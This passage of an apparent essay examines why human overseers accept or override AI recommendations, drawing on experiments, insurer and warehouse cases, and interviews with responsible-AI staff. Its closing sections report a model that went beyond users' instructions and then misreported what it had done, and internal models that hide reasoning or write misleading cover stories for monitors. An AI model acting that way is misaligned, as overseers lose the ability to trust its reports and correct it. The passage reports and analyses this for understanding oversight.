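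The evidence that people follow a superior's instructions comes from settings other than AI oversight. The participants who cut a single parent's salary were following a boss's instructions and had no AI recommendation to review. The managers in Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh's 2024 experiment received unjust recommendations, and their behaviour gives little support to the idea that people obey an algorithm as they would an authority. A manager who orders staff to follow the model may well influence them more than the model does, but this inference combines findings from two different situations.

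The evidence on social norms comes entirely from other settings: a game with disappearing coins and a story about a consulting report. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing loan officers the same biased offers and telling some that their colleagues usually accept the model's price, and others that their colleagues usually override it. They could vary a manager's instruction in the same way, and tell officers in advance whether the officer or the manager would have to answer a complaint.

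## When the overseer's own preferences decide

A loan officer may accept the 12% offer to the woman without considering the bank's profit or his colleagues' habits. He may believe that women repay late, or he may want to go home. His own preference therefore competes with the employer's goal and the responsible-AI principle.

An overseer's preference can come from taste, belief or convenience. A loan officer who prefers dealing with men would favour them even if he knew that women repaid just as reliably. One who wrongly believes that women default more often might change his mind if he saw the repayment figures. Figures and moral arguments will have little effect on an officer who wants to avoid writing a memo.

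The acceptance model already counts convenience as part of k, the burden of an override. Taste and belief need a term of their own:

bG + k + t > pF + m

The term t is the amount the officer would pay to see the recommended outcome happen, and it is negative if he dislikes that outcome. In the earlier example, he accepted the 12% offer because €26 outweighed €22. Suppose he likes the woman and would pay €5 to spare her the higher price. Then t is −€5, the left side falls to €21, and he overrides the recommendation. The bank's records now show that he stopped a discriminatory offer, though he would have approved it for a woman he liked less.

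### How selective adherence works

Selective adherence doesn't require dishonesty. The officer forms an impression of the applicant, perhaps from a name or a short conversation, before he sees the model's recommendation. If the recommendation agrees with his impression, he accepts it. If it doesn't, he wonders what data the model used and rereads the file for something it missed. Most files contain something, such as a late phone bill or a gap between jobs, and he enters that as his reason for overriding the recommendation. He needs less evidence to reject advice he dislikes than advice he likes.

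In a hypothetical example, a fair model reviews 100 local and 100 foreign applicants and recommends the same number of loans in each group. The loan officer distrusts foreigners.

| | Local applicants | Foreign applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loans the model recommends | 70 | 70 |
| Recommended loans the officer refuses | 0 | 10 |
| Recommended refusals the officer turns into loans | 10 | 0 |
| Loans the officer approves | 80 | 60 |

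He followed the model in 90% of cases in both groups, but his overrides differed in direction between the groups, so a bank that compared only his override rates would find nothing wrong.

He can also explain them well. He tells his manager that the ten foreign applicants looked risky, which sounds loyal to the bank, and tells the compliance office that a rigid model had been unfair to ten good local customers, which sounds like a defence of fairness. Both explanations may be false even if he believes them. An observer could also mistake loyalty for prejudice. If the bank had told its officers to be careful with short credit histories, a loyal, unprejudiced officer would also refuse more people who had recently moved to the country.

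### Advice that people wanted to hear

Some of the first experimental evidence comes from public administration. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about those teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's predictions than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions. The researchers did not find this pattern in a further study with civil servants. They suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

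Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, looked at professional intuition rather than ethnic stereotypes. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to choose between two locations to wait for suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In the robbery, one location was near the highway, which other officers had told the researchers was the usual escape route. A mock AI recommended the location that fitted this kind of police knowledge in some cases and the other location in the rest. Some officers also saw a short explanation of the advice.

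Officers trusted the AI more when it agreed with police intuition, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no significant difference. Average trust in advice that disagreed with police intuition was still above the midpoint of the scale, at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, so Selten and colleagues' statement that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought is too strong.

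The effect on behaviour is also less certain than the effect on trust. Selten and colleagues tested whether agreement raised trust and whether officers who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. By their estimates, each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the AI by about 28%. At that rate, the 0.4-point increase from agreement would raise an officer's chance of following the AI from, say, 70% to about 72%. Agreement may also affect choices without changing trust, since an officer who already wants to wait by the highway will go there whatever he thinks of the AI.

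Trusting advice that fits what one already knows can also be reasonable. If robbers nearly always take the highway, an AI that sends officers elsewhere has probably made a mistake. The experiment shows that prior views matter, but it can't distinguish prejudice from expertise.

Managers who rate their staff have a more obvious personal interest. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, about 60% of managers used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only about 42% used it when it was low.

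Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee rather than about technical faults in the algorithm. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a 2022 conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, attributes the gap to this motive. The later account reports only a correlation between the worry and the reluctance to give the low rating, so the reluctance may have other causes.

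These managers were not putting their employer first, since a company that buys such an algorithm wants more objective ratings for deciding bonuses and promotions. Uneven leniency is also unfair, because an employee whose manager dreads an awkward conversation gets a better rating than an equally weak colleague with a blunter manager. Humphreys points out that it may not even help the employee who gets the better rating, because staff whose weaknesses go unmentioned miss the support they need to improve.

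The researchers also gave some managers the right to change the final score. Those managers used low ratings no more often than managers who could not change it. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people used a model more when they could adjust its answers, but those participants had no relationship to protect.

Another group could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback. In this group 63% used the low rating, and the gap disappeared. UNSW BusinessThink attributes the improvement to managers' sense that they understood the algorithm. More use does not necessarily mean more accurate ratings, because a manager who can choose the weights may choose ones that raise a favourite's score.

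Managers gave lenient ratings long before these algorithms existed. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers were more lenient when they had strong relationships with employees and when information was harder to gather. A company that sees only a generous rating can't tell whether the manager favored the employee or wanted to avoid the work of gathering information.

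### Advice that people followed regardless

Overseers' own preferences do not always decide. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that a biased AI did not mainly influence people who already shared its bias. They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Participants picked candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high in status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low, such as housekeeper.

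In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with work histories of similar quality. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers dropped any scenario in which a participant chose that candidate. They dropped others because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 scenarios.

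Participants completed the first scenario without AI and the others with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models ranked White candidates highest for the same jobs. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

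| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices shifted almost exactly as much as its recommendations did, in either direction. Participants resisted severe bias slightly, but it still had a large effect. For low-status jobs, they chose two White candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates and 14% of the time when it recommended none.

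Despite the 90% figure, candidates from the other group were still often chosen, because participants had to pick three of four qualified people, so at least one from each group got through. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, each of them had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others had about a 55% chance. Without an AI, every candidate had about a 75% chance.

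<br>

Participants' own views made surprisingly little difference to whom they chose. Wilson and colleagues gave them an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how closely a person links two ideas, in this case race and social status. They also asked participants directly how competent they thought each group was. On average, participants linked White people with high status, but neither measure helped to predict their choices.

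Taking the association test before choosing candidates seemed to affect people's choices. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13%. In the comparison of White and Asian candidates, preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs fell by about 13% instead. The test changed the overall relation between a job's status and the candidates people chose, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

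Wilson and colleagues present the test as a way to make people more resilient to biased AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the reported effect combines choices made with and without AI recommendations. Taking the test may have made people think about stereotypes in general without making them better at resisting the AI.

Participants who called the recommendations unimportant may have shown selective adherence. Compared with having no AI, their choices changed by only 4% on average when the severe AI's bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They may have recognised and rejected the familiar kind of discrimination, or they may have welcomed a reason to favour candidates who usually lose out. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the AI's importance after making their choices.

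The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, and their own stated preferences predicted some of their choices. Wilson's participants may have followed the AI more often partly because they had little else to base their choices on. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. No one warned them about the AI's bias either, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

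Police officers and managers, by contrast, had knowledge or relationships that gave them their own views. Overseers may therefore rely more on their own preferences when they already care about the answer, and more on the AI when they don't. For example, an officer with strong feelings about foreign applicants could override the model on their files and accept its recommendations on everyone else's without scrutiny.

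Newer experiments also cast doubt on selective adherence as a general law. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from an AI made people's choices more alike, even though most of the tasks had no objectively correct answer. If people had used the advice only to confirm what they already wanted, their choices would have stayed as different as before. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, which could make a biased adviser harder to notice.

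People don't always look for agreement when they choose an adviser, either. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) could consult one of three AI advisers about a dilemma. One shared their values and recommended the decision those values favoured, one recommended that decision for other reasons, and one shared their values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose the last most often, 40% of the time, against 31% and 29% for the other two. But asking for a second opinion is easier than acting on it, and a loan officer usually can't choose which model advises him.

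### When the overseer knows something the model doesn't

An override based on personal judgment can still be justified. A loan officer may know that an applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, or that a local factory is about to close. If he overrides the model for that reason, he serves the bank and treats the applicant fairly, because he has judged her on her actual circumstances. The main argument for discretion, according to Selten and colleagues, is that general rules rarely fit every local situation and no model can include all the relevant facts. But their findings also show that an officer who trusts his own judgment may resist a fair AI as well as correct a faulty one.

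Knowledge and favouritism can affect the same decision. *The Role of Supervisor Incentives* used records from a large car dealership in Taiwan. Supervisors gave higher subjective ratings to people they had worked with longer, and lower ratings to people further from their own age. But the ratings also predicted employees' later performance, even after controlling for objective results. The supervisors seem to have known something useful that the sales figures missed. Replacing their ratings with a formula to remove favouritism would have lost that knowledge too.

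A bank could try to tell the two apart by checking how its officers' overrides turn out. The officer turned ten recommended refusals of local applicants into loans. If nine of the ten repay, he probably did know something. But the bank will never learn whether the ten foreign applicants he refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. The repayment data would make him look like a good judge of character because it would not include his worst mistakes.

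Even accurate knowledge can lead to unequal treatment. An officer who chats easily with people from his own town will hear about their new jobs and generous parents, which give him good reasons to override the model for them. A foreign applicant with the same prospects may never get the chance to mention them. The officer can favour locals this way without disliking anyone. Telling him to ignore what he knows would make his decisions less accurate, so to treat applicants equally he would have to ask them all the same questions.

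Better explanations from the model probably won't stop overseers from following their own preferences. Explanations had little effect on the police officers, and Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether people rely on AI appropriately also depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

### How a study could separate the three influences

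To learn why an officer accepts or overrides an unfair offer, researchers would have to measure his preferences, then vary the employer's interest and the stated principle independently. They could also show him the same file twice, some weeks apart, with the applicant's gender reversed, so that the woman is offered 12% and the man 9% in one version and the reverse in the other. The table shows what three imaginary officers would do.

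| Officer | If the bank begins to profit from the unfair offer | If someone reminds him of the principle | If the genders are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the bank | Accepts more often | No change, unless he expects a fine | No change |
| Cares only about the principle | No change | Overrides more often, if he had overlooked the problem | No change |
| Cares only about whom he prefers | No change | No change | Accepts one offer and overrides the other |

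Real officers will be a mixture, so the aim would be to estimate how much each change moves them.

If the bank's own management reminds an officer that pricing by gender is forbidden and he stops doing it, he may be obeying his employer, as the interviewed professionals said they would. A reminder from a regulator or a professional association would better test whether he is acting on principle, especially if the researchers also made clear that no one would be fined.

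Measuring preferences before a decision may influence the decision, as a test about race and status seems to have done in Wilson's experiment. Measuring them afterwards is also unreliable, because people may adjust their stated views to fit what they have just done. Researchers could instead measure preferences several weeks before the decision, among questions on other subjects, so that officers would be less likely to connect the questions with the decision.

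Researchers could borrow from related studies to work out whether an overseer's preference reflects taste, belief or convenience. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who doubt algorithms' ability from people who simply dislike choosing them, and varies the information participants receive. In lending, showing loan officers that women and men repay equally well should change the decisions of officers who mistakenly believed otherwise, but not of those who simply prefer male customers. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, had online participants act as supervisors. They varied whether a worker's pay depended on the rating, whether the supervisor earned money for accuracy and how precise the supervisor's information was. A similar experiment with an AI adviser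 could show whether overseers are being kind, careless or badly informed.

Results would be hardest to interpret if the influences depended on each other. Brief, Dietz and colleagues (2000) came close to this design in *Just Doing Business*, before AI advisers were common. In two hiring experiments, they measured participants' prejudice against Black people and varied whether a superior gave a business reason for discriminating. Participants discriminated more when a legitimate superior gave them such a reason, and the reason had more effect on prejudiced participants.

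At a hypothetical lender, 10% of unprejudiced officers and 12% of prejudiced ones refuse a creditworthy foreign applicant when they have no business reason to do so. After a manager remarks that foreign customers are expensive to chase for late payments, the figures rise to 15% and 40%, increases of 5 and 28 percentage points. Loyalty and prejudice together explain the extra 23 points, because the prejudiced officers needed an excuse and the manager supplied it. *Organizational Characteristics as a Justification of Employment Discrimination* describes the same mechanism, in which a company's policies can lead people to act on a prejudice they would otherwise hold back.

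The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. *Employment discrimination* (2005) could not replicate the finding with the same kind of openly stated prejudice, but found a similar pattern with implicit attitudes. Neither study gave participants a recommendation from an AI, which might serve as an excuse even without a manager's remark.

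## Evidence from workplaces: quotas, job risk and responsible-AI staff

Participants in the salary experiments risked a few cents at most by defying the boss, but a nurse who keeps departing from her employer's software may lose her job. Most of the evidence about people in her position comes from journalists, lawsuits and official investigations, and the employers dispute much of it. Other evidence comes from interviews with staff whose job is to make AI products responsible, and from some recent news about decisions not to release a model.

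### Nursing-home stays and the 1% target

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more of it when a member spends fewer days in a nursing home. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought in 2020, manages nursing-home stays for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others and predicts the length of their stay. The goal of saving money competes with the principle that coverage should depend on the individual patient's needs.

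The health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, using internal communications and interviews with five former employees, patients' families and outside experts. *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), an article from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to 1%. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and adds that employees who did not keep to the predictions risked dismissal.

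A margin of 1% leaves little room for judgment. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If her employer applies the target to all of them together, she can exceed the predictions by ten days in total, and one patient who recovers slowly from a stroke could use up all ten. After that, for each patient who stays longer than predicted, she would have to find another who can leave early.

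On paper, these coordinators can override the software. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a February court filing, states that a coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who can't establish that a longer stay is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who can end coverage. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

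The rule that no nurse can cut off a patient may protect patients less than it seems to. The only decision a coordinator can make alone is to approve more days, which makes her miss her target. If she refers the case to a doctor on the predicted date, she stays on track to meet her target without having denied anything herself.

STAT and the company disagree about what happened next.

| Question | STAT's reporting | naviHealth executives' statements to the court |
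|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to review a stay? | The company told coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date | nH Predict helps to set the date, but the coordinator decides, using clinical judgment |
| How do doctors decide? | They deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued for more time | They apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict |
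| What is the prediction for? | Keeping stays close to the projected length | Planning ahead, for example by arranging home care |

The five former employees may have grievances against the company, and they are a small part of a workforce that now includes about 2,300 clinicians. The executives made their statements in a lawsuit that their employer wants to win. The internal communications are stronger evidence of the target because they don't depend on anyone's memory. When STAT's series appeared, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict works in practice, so outsiders could not check whether the predicted dates were medically sound.

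The two accounts directly conflict only on the doctors. A company can formally leave every decision to people and still set a target that makes one decision much easier than the other. Automation bias is also possible. According to the filings, from 2019 to May 2023 naviHealth's reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. The company says no doctor ever relied on these reports to deny care, but if the doctors saw them, the predictions might have influenced some who felt no pressure.

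There is also a case for the target. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs and that reviewing treatment is an accepted way to reduce unnecessary care. Some patients stay longer than they need to, and a target could serve them and the insurer if coordinators were free to exceed it for patients who recover slowly. But STAT found no allowance for differences in patients' health.

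### The lawsuits so far

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken complaint*, 2023). The *Barrows complaint* (2023) makes the same allegation against Humana, another naviHealth customer, and adds that employees who deviated from the predictions faced discipline and dismissal regardless of what the patient needed. Both complaints cite STAT's investigation, so they provide less independent evidence than two lawsuits might seem to.

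No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth are about whether it kept a contractual promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict decides coverage in her March *Order* (2026), but she required the company to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had called this request irrelevant and burdensome.

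Those records might show how many coordinators missed the target, what happened to them, and whether those who approved the most extra days left sooner than their colleagues. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna were all still defending suits over algorithmic denials as of late September.

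Potter also corrects a claim that was spreading on social media that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The families allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, out of 10,000 patients with denials, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't use those 18 wins to estimate how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

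Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) and won more than 80% of those appeals. The 12% is so much higher than the 0.2% that the two figures probably count different things. On either figure, most of a reviewer's denials are never appealed. In the acceptance model, this means a low chance of detection. It also gives a reviewer who is often wrong little opportunity to find out.

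### What the insurers' own documents show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on material that journalists did not have. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving hospital, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

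These findings from company records don't show that the 1% target caused the increase. They count requests for approval before admission, while the target applied to the length of stays that had already begun. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing several kinds of automation at the time. The investigators call the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible. *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a UnitedHealthcare spokesperson said the investigators had mischaracterised the company's clinical practices and ignored government criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

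In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model for handling authorisations and found that staff using it processed cases faster and refused more of them. According to minutes from the company committee overseeing the model, the extra refusals were due to evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

The explanation the committee accepted suited the company financially, but it may be correct, since a good model should catch things that tired reviewers overlook. The same result would also appear if reviewers had begun to go along with the model. To distinguish the two, the company could have asked doctors to review the extra refusals without telling them what the model had recommended.

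CVS's documents are more explicit about money. The company tested a predictive model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. It also dropped a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Managers made these choices before any nurse or doctor opened a file, so a reviewer could treat every patient fairly and still have no influence over which patients needed authorisation.

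Medical reviewers at Humana provide a rare example of reviewers changing a company's practice. Some of them objected to suggesting hospice care, which Medicare Advantage doesn't cover, as an alternative to a long-term hospital. Medical directors removed the suggestion from the company's response letters, although it remained in some training materials. The objection did not concern an algorithm, and the investigators could not establish how far Humana used automation to refuse requests. Still, the case suggests that reviewers are more likely to bring about change when they object together to a general practice than when they contest cases individually.

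The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) returned to the subject in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, noting that large insurers have since claimed to be reducing the burden of prior authorisation. Requiring authorisation less often would help patients whatever the reviewers' incentives, but it would not change how they treat the remaining requests.

### Seconds per denial at Cigna

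Doctors at the insurer Cigna were reportedly under pressure to work fast. A system called PXDX compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company considers acceptable for it, and flags any mismatch. Former employees told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that company doctors then sign the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took ten seconds.

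Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* cites ProPublica's figures that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims without reading them over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each, as in the imaginary bank's short check, would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 70 doctors over the same two months.

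The doctors were gates in Baum and Laux's sense, because Cigna relied on their signatures to issue medical denials. They could presumably have opened any file they wanted. ProPublica's reporting on PXDX describes no quota for denials, but Cigna stood to save millions of dollars when patients did not appeal, and it had built a system in which doctors normally signed without reading the files.

Cigna defended the system in a statement read to ProPublica's Maya Miller during an interview on OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster. The company said PXDX lets it pay claims quickly and gives medical directors more time for complex reviews. It added that a denial should not cost patients anything extra if they use providers in its network. Miller agreed that the system automatically approves some claims, when the diagnosis and treatment match.

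Part of this defence is reasonable. If 50 claims have the same mismatch, a doctor may need to consider the rule only once. But she would still miss the patient whose file contains a good reason for an unusual test, and finding that patient is the main purpose of having a doctor review the claim.

A second investigation of Cigna, by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, shows more clearly how an employer can create this pressure. Dr Debby Day reviewed claims there for 15 years. Nurses had flagged her cases for denial, so she was not overseeing an AI, but her position was otherwise similar to that of someone who does. According to the version republished by PNHP, an association of doctors who favour public health insurance, Cigna tracked its medical directors' output on a monthly dashboard and sent it to more than 70 of them, so that each could compare their count with the others'. Day and two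 other former medical directors took this to mean that Cigna valued speed.

Day was consistently slower than her colleagues and had begun to push back. She retired in 2022, after Cigna put her on a performance improvement programme, according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna*. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials. It also says it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects them to review every case independently.

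A dashboard that counts only finished cases rewards whichever decision is quicker. Day's cases arrived with a recommendation to deny, so agreeing was quick and disagreeing meant reading the file. Had the nurses recommended approval, the same dashboard would have encouraged approvals. An employer can therefore truthfully say it never asked anyone to deny care, even though the default recommendation and the pressure to work quickly together encourage denials.

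### Supervisors at an Amazon warehouse

Supervisors at Amazon were in a different position, because the company's productivity system could discipline workers without them. For *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (The Verge), Lecher (2019) obtained a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described the system to US labour officials. It tracked how fast each worker at a Baltimore warehouse handled goods and generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon said supervisors could override the process.

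By its own figures, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018 at the warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff. After the article appeared, Amazon denied that an automatic system terminates employees and said that it gives workers support and coaching before dismissing them. Both statements could be accurate if the software produced the notice and a manager confirmed it.

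The number of dismissals that supervisors overrode is missing. The override would have been a real protection if they had stopped another 300, but would have protected few workers in practice if they had stopped only three. A supervisor might know that a worker was slow because she was ill or a machine had broken down, but he has little to gain from protecting her if he answers for his team's output.

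### Staff who work on responsible AI

Technology companies also employ people to examine AI products before customers get them. Their task resembles that of the bank's risk committee, which can test a model and limit it in advance, but interview studies from the early 2020s suggest that many of these employees had much less authority.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. The practitioners described companies that commonly acted on fairness only after outside pressure, such as bad press or the prospect of regulation. Fairness work was often not clearly part of anyone's job. Companies also rewarded goals that did not match their mission statements, so time spent making a model fairer could leave an employee with less to show at an appraisal.

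Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Companies prioritised product launches and rewarded measurable results, but ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these employees depended on. People who raised ethical issues therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

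For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns the workers had identified themselves, which ranged from simple bugs to military uses. Even engineers with relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and insecure personal circumstances, such as a visa that depends on the job, made it harder to press them.

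All three studies rely on what volunteers chose to tell researchers, and those volunteers may have been unusually frustrated or committed. The studies cannot show what share of concerns companies ignored. They also don't show that managers always knew about a concern and preferred profit, since some concerns never reached anyone who could act on them.

Staff without a veto have to persuade, and at a company that rewards measurable results, the obvious way is to present ethics as good business. A fairness specialist at the bank would probably succeed with this argument if she objected to refusing creditworthy women, but she would have more trouble objecting to the profitable 12% offer. After arguing from profit in the first case, she may find it harder to argue in the second that the bank should not decide based on profit.

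Even senior employees can fail to persuade their employer and end up leaving, as two public disputes show. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

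Leaving can also cost employees money. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox the same month that OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This gave some people who had lost an internal argument a strong financial reason not to mention it. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that the provision should not have existed, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

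### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and Codex in October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report. The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

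This is better evidence than a promise in a policy document, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. It is harder to judge how much weight the company gave to safety, because an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a poor product. A single bad incident could drive away customers who let the agent work on their code. The decision therefore partly resembles the case of the creditworthy woman refused for her nationality, where fairness and profit both favour an override.

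The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A harder test would be a model that pleases customers, brings in a lot of money and puts mainly other people at risk.

It also matters whether the researchers had the power to block the release. The company cancelled it after they raised concerns, but that doesn't show whether they could have stopped it against the wishes of OpenAI's executives. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before it is released. These reviews let reviewers stop a model, but an executive who can overrule them may still let it through.

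### Employees who doubt the next models

Two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

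OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The employees fear what executives might do, but they don't report a dangerous release that someone tried and failed to prevent. Two dozen anonymous sources can establish that there is a serious debate, but not what share of the staff takes each side. The employees' fears are also compatible with OpenAI's decision in September, since a company might hold back one flawed model and still give in when a competitor releases a much stronger model.

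Objecting may be less risky for these employees than it was for the people Ali and colleagues studied, because some of their superiors now express the same worry in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. An employee who repeats what the chief executive has said is fairly safe, but she takes a bigger risk if she argues that a particular model with a launch date and expected revenue should not be released.

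Reviewers of these models also face a difficulty that loan officers do not. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In signal detection terms, this lowers reviewers' sensitivity, their ability to tell dangerous models from safe ones. If executives also expect firm proof of danger before they give up a launch, reviewers will miss more dangerous models, even if everyone wants to find them. If a company instead required proof of safety, reviewers would have grounds to hold back a model when they could not see what it was doing.

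A company could still earn money from a model that its own staff consider too dangerous to release. One option under discussion is to reserve the strongest models for internal use and sell products made with their help, in areas such as science and business software. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Conflicts that stay private

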